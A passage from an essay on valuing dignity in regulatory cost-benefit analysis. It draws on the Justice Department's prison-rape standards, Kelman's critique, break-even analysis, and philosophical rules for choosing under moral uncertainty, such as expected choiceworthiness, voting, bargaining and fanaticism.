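One reason for doubt is that how much people will pay depends on how much money they have. If someone earning $20,000 would pay $200 for this independence and someone earning $200,000 would pay $2,000, the richer person's independence counts ten times as much. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars, and *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could do so. Weighting dollars in inverse proportion to income would make the two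 benefits equal.

But weights don't help if willingness to pay is the wrong thing to measure. Disabled people have a legal right to access whether or not they would pay much for it. Sunstein accepts this but thinks an agency still has to give dignity some value, and the $200 might, in his view, be a lower bound.

In 2012 the Department of Justice had to put a monetary value on preventing sexual abuse when it issued national standards for prisons, jails and other places of detention. Its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) used two methods. One started from a survey that asked members of the public how much extra tax they would pay to reduce various crimes in their communities by 10%, and gave a value of about $310,000 for sparing one adult the most serious kind of abuse. The other added up victims' medical and other costs, including an amount for pain and suffering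 drawn mainly from jury awards, and came to $480,000.

The survey asked about crime in general, and some people may care less about crimes against prisoners. The department refused to lower the figure to account for this, because Congress had passed the law partly to counteract that attitude. One organisation wanted to double the figure because the government has a special responsibility for people it locks up, but the department left it at about $310,000. The figure therefore reflects two moral judgments that the department could not have drawn from any survey.

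The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark* calls the exercise morally twisted. Rape is a crime, it argues, and treating it as a market exchange ignores the coercion that makes it rape. But the department didn't ask victims to name a price, and courts already award money for rape without suggesting that anyone may buy the right to commit it. Still, a value of $480,000 implies that a measure costing $1 million for each such victim spared isn't worth it unless it has other benefits, which is hard to say to the next victim. Any limited budget implies a figure like this, though, even if nobody writes it down.

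### Kelman and his critics

In 1981 Steven Kelman, of Harvard's Kennedy School, published an ethical critique of cost-benefit analysis in the magazine Regulation. He concluded that some health, safety and environmental measures are morally right even when their costs exceed their benefits, and that nobody should support efforts to put dollar values on things that aren't for sale. He also concluded that regulators were already paying enough attention to costs and benefits. The magazine printed several replies in its next issue.

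Kelman argued that people value some things specially, and that thinking about them in terms of money contaminates them. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong called this silly as an approach to personal decisions. He wrote that he might specially value a family relationship, but how often he phoned still depended on long-distance rates. His example shows that cost affects how much people do for something they cherish, but it answers only part of Kelman's point because it doesn't show that they would sell the relationship at some price.

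DeLong had a better argument about rights. Cleaner air might let one asthmatic stay in town but put 1,000 people out of work, or it might let 1,000 asthmatics stay and put one person out of work. These choices differ morally, but saying that asthmatics have a right to clean air doesn't distinguish them. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission added that if agencies don't compare costs and benefits, people will die needlessly, because some programmes will save few lives per dollar while others could save many. They also asked who would do the "deliberate reflection" by which Kelman wanted to balance rights and duties, and suspected that officials would use it to disguise favours to special interests.

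The economist Robert Solow advised Kelman to read "willingness to sacrifice" wherever he saw "willingness to pay". If a hospital must choose between more beds and more preventive treatment, it trades lives against lives, and money is a convenient unit. This is a good reply to the complaint that pricing is vulgar. But Solow also said that, according to textbooks on cost-benefit analysis, some ethical principles can override the result completely. He thus concedes Kelman's first conclusion, at least in principle, but leaves open which principles have this power. The replies are much stronger against Kelman's second conclusion, because of the three economists' point about needless deaths.

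### Describing dignity in words

The legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky thinks agencies shouldn't convert dignity into money. She wants them to describe it with "qualitative specificity" alongside the costs and benefits they have priced, stating whose dignity is at stake and how the rule would affect it. The law professor Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, mentions several of her examples, including rules that protect patients' health information and rules that let disabled people use bathrooms without personal assistance. But Posner suspects agencies can sometimes put a price on such benefits.

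Benefits that regulators can describe but not price can affect whether a rule goes ahead. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, at a projected cost of $546 million to $620 million, though it could price only $265 million to $396 million of the benefits. According to Sunstein, the department also noted that many of the victims would be very young children, and that some of the drivers would be their parents, who would suffer for the rest of their lives. It added that disabled and old people have unusual difficulty getting out of the way, and that the cameras would make parking easier.

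Most of these are consequences that nobody had measured. Only fairness to disabled and old people looks like a different kind of reason. When an agency groups them all under one heading, it is hard to tell whether the agency needs better data or a moral argument.

The main objection to descriptions is that regulators can use them to justify any rule. Posner reports a worry that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could defend every limit on pollution by saying that sick people undergo undignified procedures in hospital. The worry is plausible because Bayefsky found an EPA analysis that mentioned the "loss of dignity and personal control" in a slow death. Posner says that if that were enough to justify a rule, little would be left of cost-benefit analysis.

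Describing an indignity specifically helps show whether a rule addresses it directly. The bathroom rule removes the humiliation of having to ask someone for help. A pollution limit affects dignity only by protecting people's health, as a vaccine or a safer road would, so dignity gives the EPA no special reason to prefer the pollution limit. But a specific description doesn't show how much money is worth spending to prevent the indignity, and it would be the same whether a bathroom rule cost $10 million or $10 billion.

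Agencies can also easily leave out descriptions, since the 2011 order says that they "may" consider dignity, not that they must. Unpriced benefits are easy to neglect anyway, as the experiments with hotels and charities suggest. Farber's *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) argues that agencies under President Trump seem blind to key benefits of the regulations they are rolling back. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which is about oil and gas wells, has a section that discusses unquantified provisions in words, but it is less than a page long.

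### How many victims would be enough?

In break-even analysis, an agency works out how large the uncertain or unpriced benefits would have to be to justify the cost, then judges whether they are likely to be that large. One example is the prison standards, which covered staffing, video monitoring, training and audits, among other things. They would cost $6.9 billion over fifteen years, or $468.5 million a year after discounting, if every facility in the country complied fully.

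The Department of Justice didn't know how much abuse the standards would prevent, so it calculated how much they would need to prevent. For police and court lockups, where it had no count of victims, it took these steps:

1. It divided the total yearly harm from sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities, about $51.9 billion, by the 209,400 victims. This gave an average of $247,760 per victim, across everything from violent rape to touching.
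2. It estimated that the standards would cost lockups $95.5 million a year.
3. It divided the cost by the average harm: $95.5 million / $247,760 = 385 victims.

For prisons, it compared the standards' cost of $64.9 million a year with the total harm there of $20.6 billion. The cost is 0.31% of the harm, and reducing the number of victims in prisons, 89,700, by the same percentage would mean 282 fewer victims. The calculations for other facilities use one of these two methods.

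| Type of facility | Cost per year | Fewer victims per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $64.9 million | 282 |
| Jails | $163.4 million | 686 |
| Lockups | $95.5 million | 385 |
| Community confinement | $12.8 million | 52 |
| Juvenile facilities | $131.9 million | 266 |
| All | $468.5 million | 1,671 |

With the lower values from the tax survey, the total rises to 2,228. Both figures are small compared with 209,400, and the department thought it entirely plausible that the standards would do at least this well.

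This calculation still puts a price on rape, but the department avoided forecasting how well the standards would work. It left dignity and other benefits, such as less fear among other prisoners, out of the figures and said that these made the case for the standards even stronger.

We can apply the same method to dignity. The totals in the table imply average priced benefits of about $280,000 per victim. If the standards spared only 1,000 people a year, the priced benefits would be $280 million, which is $188 million less than the cost. The standards would then be worth adopting only if dignity and the other unpriced benefits were worth at least $188,000 per victim.

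Somebody still has to judge whether they do. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, or comparing the figure with values agencies already use. For example, $188,000 is about a fiftieth of the value of a statistical life. If neither approach helps, the agency can at least state the conditions under which the rule would be justified. Someone who thinks dignity and money have no common scale may be unable to say whether $188,000 is too much, but could probably agree that $1 is not too much and $1 billion is.

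The method is much less useful when dignity limits what someone may do. At $9 million a life, the 19.9 lives in the consent case are valued at about $179 million. An official could ask whether the missing consent is worth more than that, but the patient would reply that consent can't be traded for money.

### What outsiders can challenge

Monetary values give critics something specific to challenge. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the Department of Justice first suggested that rape without physical force was only a fifth as bad as rape with it. After members of the public objected, the department gave the two the same value in its final analysis. The Center finds it appalling that the department needed to be told. That criticism seems fair, but if officials had written only that both were "serious harms", nobody outside the department could have known that they ranked one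 so far below the other.

Break-even analysis lets critics challenge the assumption about how well a rule will work. A state juvenile justice agency told the Department of Justice that no data existed to predict the standards' effect. The department replied that this might be true, but nobody had shown that the modest effect needed to break even was unlikely. The American Action Forum, a policy group quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Prison Rape Regulations to Cost $7 Billion*, complained that the standards offered "little assurance of success". Critics can also check the arithmetic. A think tank noticed that the draft had counted the costs for lockups and community confinement but not the benefits, and the department corrected this.

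When an agency describes a benefit without quantifying it, critics can mainly ask whether the description is accurate and whether the agency is consistent. If the Department of Transportation counts parents' anguish in favour of requiring rear-view cameras in cars, it should do the same for every other rule that prevents parents from accidentally killing their children. But critics can't say how many of these deaths a rule must prevent to justify its cost unless the department gives some idea of how much the anguish matters.

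The analysis matters little if the agency would do the same thing whatever the result. The Center for Progressive Reform says this was true of the prison standards. Congress had already told the department to issue them, as long as they didn't add substantially to prisons' spending, and their cost of $468.5 million was only 0.6% of the $79.5 billion the country spent on corrections in 2008. The department could have answered this criticism by saying in advance how high a break-even number would lead it to weaken the standards.

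## Choosing when unsure which view is right

A doctor could know all the arguments about outcomes, dignity and constraints and still be unsure which view is right. Suppose the doctor is 60% confident in the outcomes view, that only outcomes count, and 40% confident in the constraint view, that testing a drug on a patient without consent is as bad as losing 100 lives. The patient hasn't consented, and the doctor has to decide today whether to test the drug.

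Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts such as whether the patient signed a form. Catholic theologians argued about it in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong, while more permissive Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. The Jesuit rule lets the doctor run the test, but the Jansenist rule forbids both options, because even refraining has a 60% chance of being wrong.

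### Does moral uncertainty make any difference?

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think that what the doctor ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on the doctor's evidence about the facts, but not on what the doctor believes about morality. So if only outcomes count, the doctor ought to run the test, even if the doctor is almost certain that running it would be wrong.

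Weatherson argues that people who hedge between moral theories care about the wrong thing. A good doctor cares about the patient and the sick, and Weatherson considers it a kind of fetish to care instead about "doing the right thing, whatever that is". Harman argues that if moral beliefs affected what people ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse them, and she thinks it never does. Hedden objects that hedging requires comparing how much is at stake on different theories, which he thinks nobody can do.

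In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply to Weatherson that a person can care about both the patient and acting rightly. They point out that Weatherson allows someone to avoid an act because it might be cowardly. If so, the doctor can surely avoid the test because it might wrong the patient. They agree with Harman that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. But someone who has studied the arguments as carefully as they can, and still can't tell what is right, is in a very different position.

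They also give the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but isn't sure. The risotto might be better and can't be worse, so it would be odd for her to order the foie gras. If that's right, at least some moral doubts should affect what people do. Weatherson and the others can still insist that a person who hedges sensibly may do something wrong, just as a careful doctor may prescribe the wrong drug.

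Hedden's objection is harder to answer, and it returns whenever a rule takes account of stakes.

### Following the most probable theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory one thinks most likely to be true. The doctor is 60% confident in the outcomes view, so the doctor runs the test.

A problem with this rule is that its verdict can depend on how theories are counted. Suppose the doctor learns that the outcomes view comes in two versions, which differ slightly about what makes a life go well, and gives each 30%. The constraint view, at 40%, is now the favourite, so the doctor must refrain, even though nothing about the patient, the drug or the 1,000 people has changed.

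Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who in 2014 defended the rule of following the theory one finds most probable, proposed treating two theories as one only if a person is certain that they will never differ on what to do. This makes almost everybody's favourite theory very improbable. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Tracy gives utilitarianism 2% and splits the other 98% equally among 98 theories that give extra weight to people who are badly off. All 98 require one act and utilitarianism requires another. Tracy has to follow utilitarianism because no other theory has more than 1%. Gustafsson has since given up the rule for a different reason. It can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an alternative according to every theory the person takes seriously.

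One could choose the act most likely to be right, adding up the probabilities of all the theories that favour it. Tracy would then side with the 98, and splitting the outcomes view would make no difference to the doctor. But both rules ignore how wrong an act might be. Suppose the patient will wake up in an hour and is 99% likely to agree to the test. On the outcomes view, testing now is worth 19.9 lives and asking first is worth 19.7. Under both rules, the doctor should test without asking. This would gain 0.2 lives, but at a 40% risk of doing something almost as bad as losing 100 lives.

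### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The main alternative is to calculate expected value across theories instead of outcomes. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given theory, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

| Option | Outcomes view (60%) | Constraint view (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
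| Test | 19.9 | 19.9 − 100 = −80.1 | −20.1 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the doctor should refrain, although they think testing is probably right. Both views count the 19.9 expected lives, but the constraint view, in which the doctor has 40% confidence, also subtracts 100 for the missing consent. The total is therefore 19.9 − 40 = −20.1. Testing would have a positive total only if the doctor's confidence in the constraint view were below 19.9%. The doctor doesn't need an exact weight for consent, because spreading the 40% over weights from 50 to 150 lives, with an average of 100, would give the same total.

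The total would also be the same for a doctor who was sure of the constraint view but thought there was a 40% chance that the patient hadn't consented. Defenders of the rule think the totals should match. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is certain that it's wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

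They also describe a case in which the best choice is certain to be slightly wrong. Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, while splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. The expected totals are therefore 50 for treating Anne, 50 for treating Charlotte and 73.5 for splitting the dose. Splitting is slightly wrong on both theories, but either of the other choices might be seriously wrong. The case has the same structure as Jill's choice between three drugs, except that Susan is unsure about a moral question rather than a medical one.

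The rule can be very demanding. In one example, George has saved up for his dream car, and that money could save a child's life. He thinks he is probably free to buy the car, but gives some weight to Peter Singer's view that buying it would be gravely wrong. Since giving the money away is permissible on either view, it seems that he must do so. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that George's own interests can count in favour of buying the car. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, think the problem is more fundamental, and that the dominant views about choosing under moral uncertainty leave no room for acts that are good but optional. They propose that people maximise expected utility relative to any preferences it is permissible to have, so that more than one choice can be acceptable.

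### Is a life worth the same on both views?

The table gives a life the same weight on both views. If a life had three times as much weight on the outcomes view as on the constraint view, the expected value of testing would be 0.6 × 59.7 − 0.4 × 80.1 = 3.8, and the doctor should run the test. Neither view includes a way to convert its units into the other's, so the doctor needs some other way to set the conversion rate.

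The assumption in the table comes from the "common ground" approach, which relies on finding something the theories agree about. Both views hold that lives matter and disagree only about whether consent also matters, so a natural choice is to keep the value of a life fixed and let the value of consent vary. This works well for theories that differ by one ingredient, but it's much less helpful for comparing utilitarianism with Kant's ethics, which don't share an obvious ingredient in the same form.

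MacAskill and colleagues think there is a universal scale of choiceworthiness, and that every moral theory includes claims about where acts fall on it. The outcomes view is then a family of theories that always imply the same choices but differ in how much is at stake. On one version nobody has rights, while on another people have a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. A death might matter much more on the second version, which could be the one where a life counts three times as much.

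MacAskill and colleagues suggest choosing between such versions by looking at what persuaded the person. If the doctor came to doubt the constraint view because rights began to seem like a confusion, consent should stop mattering and the value of a life should stay the same. If the doctor came to think that the sick have just as strong a claim as the patient, the value of saving them should go up. The suggestion is ingenious and sometimes plausible, but the two versions never disagree about what to do, so it's hard to see what could be evidence for one over the other.

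Another approach rescales each theory's values so that its influence is proportional to its probability. Ted Lockhart suggested making the gap between the best and worst available options the same on every theory. With only two options, the choice is then always the one the more probable theory favors. The doctor would have to run the test even if it might save only six people, for an expected gain of 0.02 lives.

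Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalising each theory's variance, a measure of how spread out its scores are, across all possible options. There are infinitely many possible options, so somebody has to decide how much weight each region of them gets, and that decision can change what the doctor should do. Suppose only three options were possible: refraining, testing the patient, and testing a volunteer for the same expected gain. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 9.4 on the outcomes view and 43.2 on the constraint view. Dividing each view's scores by its standard deviation gives testing the patient a total of 0.6 × 2.12 − 0.4 × 1.85, or about 0.5, so the doctor should test. Now replace the volunteer with a treatment that is certain to save 1,000 people and wrongs nobody, but that the doctor doesn't have. Both standard deviations are then nearly 500,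 and the total for testing the patient is slightly below zero, so the doctor should refrain.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes that people ask how much they would want an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. This makes comparison across theories easier, since all the desires belong to one person. But the choice then depends on what that person cares about, so a patient might reasonably worry about a doctor who wouldn't much mind wronging people.

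### Theories that only rank options

Some moral theories rank acts without assigning numbers to how wrong they are. Kant thought murder worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone, but it makes little sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. If the doctor has 40% confidence in a theory of this kind, there is no number to multiply the 40% by, so the doctor can't calculate an expected value.

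MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating such theories like voters, with each theory's vote weighted by its probability. They describe Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Theory | Probability | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
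| Common-sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontological | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under the theory the judge considers most probable, she should convict an innocent man. But theories with a combined probability of 65% rank a retrial above conviction, those totaling 69% rank it above acquittal, and every theory ranks it first or second. A retrial therefore seems a much better compromise than conviction.

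Head-to-head contests don't always have a winner, because with other rankings A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The Borda count avoids these cycles. It gives an option one point for coming last on a theory, two for coming next to last, and so on, then weights the points by each theory's probability and adds them up. For the doctor, testing scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and refraining scores 1.4.

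The Borda count has a well-known weakness, however. Adding an option that neither view favours can change the result. Suppose the doctor could also destroy the drug. On the outcomes view that is the worst option, since it ends any hope of a cure. On the constraint view it is worse than refraining but better than using the patient. Refraining now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and testing scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so the extra option changes the result to refraining. Voting methods also ignore how seriously wrong an option is according to each theory, which is a good reason to use them only when a theory can't be put in numerical terms.

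### Parliaments and bargains

In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates decide what to do. If they simply vote, the outcomes view wins every time because it has 60 of the 100 seats. They might do better if they could bargain, since the constraint view's delegates might give way on matters they care little about in return for protecting the patient.

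In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) take the idea of trade further. They give each theory a share of the person's resources, again in proportion to its probability, and let imaginary representatives of the theories make deals. Jane, for example, is torn between a theory on which more people should be born and one on which fewer should. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. Buying mosquito nets would be better according to both theories, so their representatives should agree to that.

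When several deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. With two theories, the best deal is the one that maximises:

(gain for theory 1) × (gain for theory 2)

Each gain is measured from what would happen without a deal. A deal that gives each theory a gain of 4 has a score of 16, while one with gains of 2 and 6 has a score of 12, so the formula tends to favour even splits. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every deal's score by ten, which leaves the ranking of deals unchanged. This has two advantages. Nobody has to compare the theories' units, and a theory doesn't gain influence just because it assigns enormous importance to everything.

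Bargaining is less attractive when there is nothing to trade. If the doctor can only test or refrain, one representative's gain is the other's loss. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two ways to proceed. The representatives could draw lots, with a 60% chance that the doctor tests. Or the doctor could do whatever the lottery would most probably pick, which is to test. Neither method depends on whether the missing consent weighs as much as 20 lives or 20 million. The three philosophers disagree about the lottery. One finds it plausible to draw lots over whether to push a man in front of a trolley, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

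The result can also depend on how many decisions are considered at once. Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories that disagree on both decisions. One gives most weight to where the money goes, and the other to not killing. Suppose that each theory assigns a value of 10 to its preferred choice on the decision it weights more and 1 to its preferred choice on the other. If Jenny draws lots for each decision separately, the expected value is 5.5 on each theory. If she takes both decisions together, she can compromise by refusing to kill and funding the prevention of extinction, which is worth 10 on each theory.

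Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any choice about how many decisions to combine is arbitrary, unless one plans a whole life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider together all the decisions they can make now. That gives a sensible answer for Jenny, but it also means that a doctor with a charity donation to make this afternoon might treat the patient differently from a doctor who donated last week.

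### When a tiny probability takes over

Suppose the doctor becomes almost certain that only outcomes count, but still gives a tiny probability to a theory on which testing without consent is as bad as losing a billion lives. If that probability is above about 1 in 50 million, the doctor maximizes expected choiceworthiness by refraining. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of enormous stakes decides a choice in this way. It can favor any course of action. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor choosing between saving a child from malaria and giving to a charity that claims to save souls from hell. The donor hardly believes in hell, but if it existed, saving a soul would be worth vastly more than saving a life, so expected choiceworthiness can favor the second charity.

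Representing an absolute prohibition as an infinite loss makes matters worse, because any probability of that loss, however small, is enough to rule out the test. But the doctor should also give some tiny probability to a theory on which letting the sick die is infinitely wrong. Then both options score minus infinity and tie, as Smith's medicines did. MacAskill and colleagues write that this sort of fanaticism "simply breaks" the rule.

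Giving such theories zero probability seems overconfident, since thoughtful people have believed them. MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the same problem arises with ordinary uncertainty about facts, because there might be a heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and they expect one solution to work for both. They add that one could treat an absolute prohibition as only ranking acts, so that it would count in proportion to its probability and wouldn't automatically override other theories.

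Perhaps people should accept fanaticism. Suppose someone can either give an extra year of life to one person out of a million, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a year and a day. The second option is better for each person, since it offers the same chance of a slightly bigger benefit, so it's hard to object to. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, and the same reasoning works for a billion people or a trillion. The usual ways to avoid fanaticism are to ignore tiny probabilities or cap how much good can count, but these lead to the same difficulties they caused for constraints under risk.

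There is also a serious argument against fanaticism, and neither it nor the argument in favor is easy to answer. Imagine a machine that tosses a coin until it lands tails and saves two lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the lives, so the expected number of lives saved is infinite. A fanatic therefore prefers a turn on the machine to any result it could produce. Having saved 1,024 people, they would want to trade that result for another turn, and the same would be true after any other result. Someone with preferences like these will sometimes give something up to avoid learning how things turned out, and can be led into a series of choices that is certain to be worse than another series they could have chosen.

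The case for accepting fanaticism seems weaker when the tiny probability is the probability that a moral theory is true. If a million people each gain a day, everyone can agree on how many people benefit. But the figure of a billion lives in the doctor's case depends on how we choose to measure a prohibition on the same scale as lives, and a different scale would remove the problem.

### One lockdown, six rules

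Public officials face these problems too. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) works through a made-up government's decision about a pandemic lockdown. The decision-maker is sure of the facts but divides their confidence among three moral theories.

| Option | Utilitarian (30%) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
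| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Each lockdown option wins under at least one rule. Maximising expected choiceworthiness and following the most probable theory both favour a full lockdown, while the Borda count and head-to-head contests favour a partial one. Choosing the option whose worst score is highest favours no lockdown. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible produces a tie between no lockdown and a full one, given van de Poel's assumptions about what each theory permits.

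Van de Poel's main objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness is that officials couldn't justify the result. Citizens can argue with a reason like "We closed the schools to protect the most vulnerable", but not with "A full lockdown scored 31". This is a fair criticism of a government that published only the total. The doctor, however, can give a good reason for refraining, which is that the patient hasn't agreed and there is a substantial chance that the lack of consent matters more than twenty lives.

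He would rather people deliberate, treating moral theories as sources of reasons that may all be relevant, and look for a reflective equilibrium. Moral doubt can then be a reason to look for new options. For example, waiting to ask a patient who has a one in four chance of agreeing is worth about 5 lives on both of the doctor's views, which is better than −20.1 for testing and 0 for doing nothing. Deliberation is good at finding such options, but a doctor who has deliberated carefully, is still split 60 to 40 and has no such option still faces the original choice.

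### Doubts about the rules themselves

A doctor who isn't sure which moral view is right is unlikely to be sure which of these rules is right. They could look for a rule for choosing between the rules, but they might doubt that one too. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project of finding rules for choosing under moral uncertainty.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can have doubts at any particular level without having doubts at every level. People run out of doubts quickly, if only because it is hard to understand what a fourth-level doubt would be. Andrew Sepielli argues that taking account of some of one's doubts may still be more rational than taking account of none. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing rules' evaluations of the options converge at higher levels, so a person could be certain what to do without knowing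 which rule is correct.

These considerations don't settle which rule the doctor should use, and there may be no perfect one. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (Côté 2023) argues that, on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any rule for moral uncertainty will sometimes give pathological results. If so, one bad result isn't enough to reject a rule, and the doctor has to ask which bad results matter in this case. The Borda count goes wrong when someone adds an irrelevant option, which is easy to check for. Expected choiceworthiness depends on the exchange rate between the two views, but the doctor's answer changes only if a life matters more than about 2.7 times as much on the outcomes view as on the constraint view. Following the most probable theory ignores a 40% chance of a grave wrong, which is the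 fault most likely to hurt the patient.
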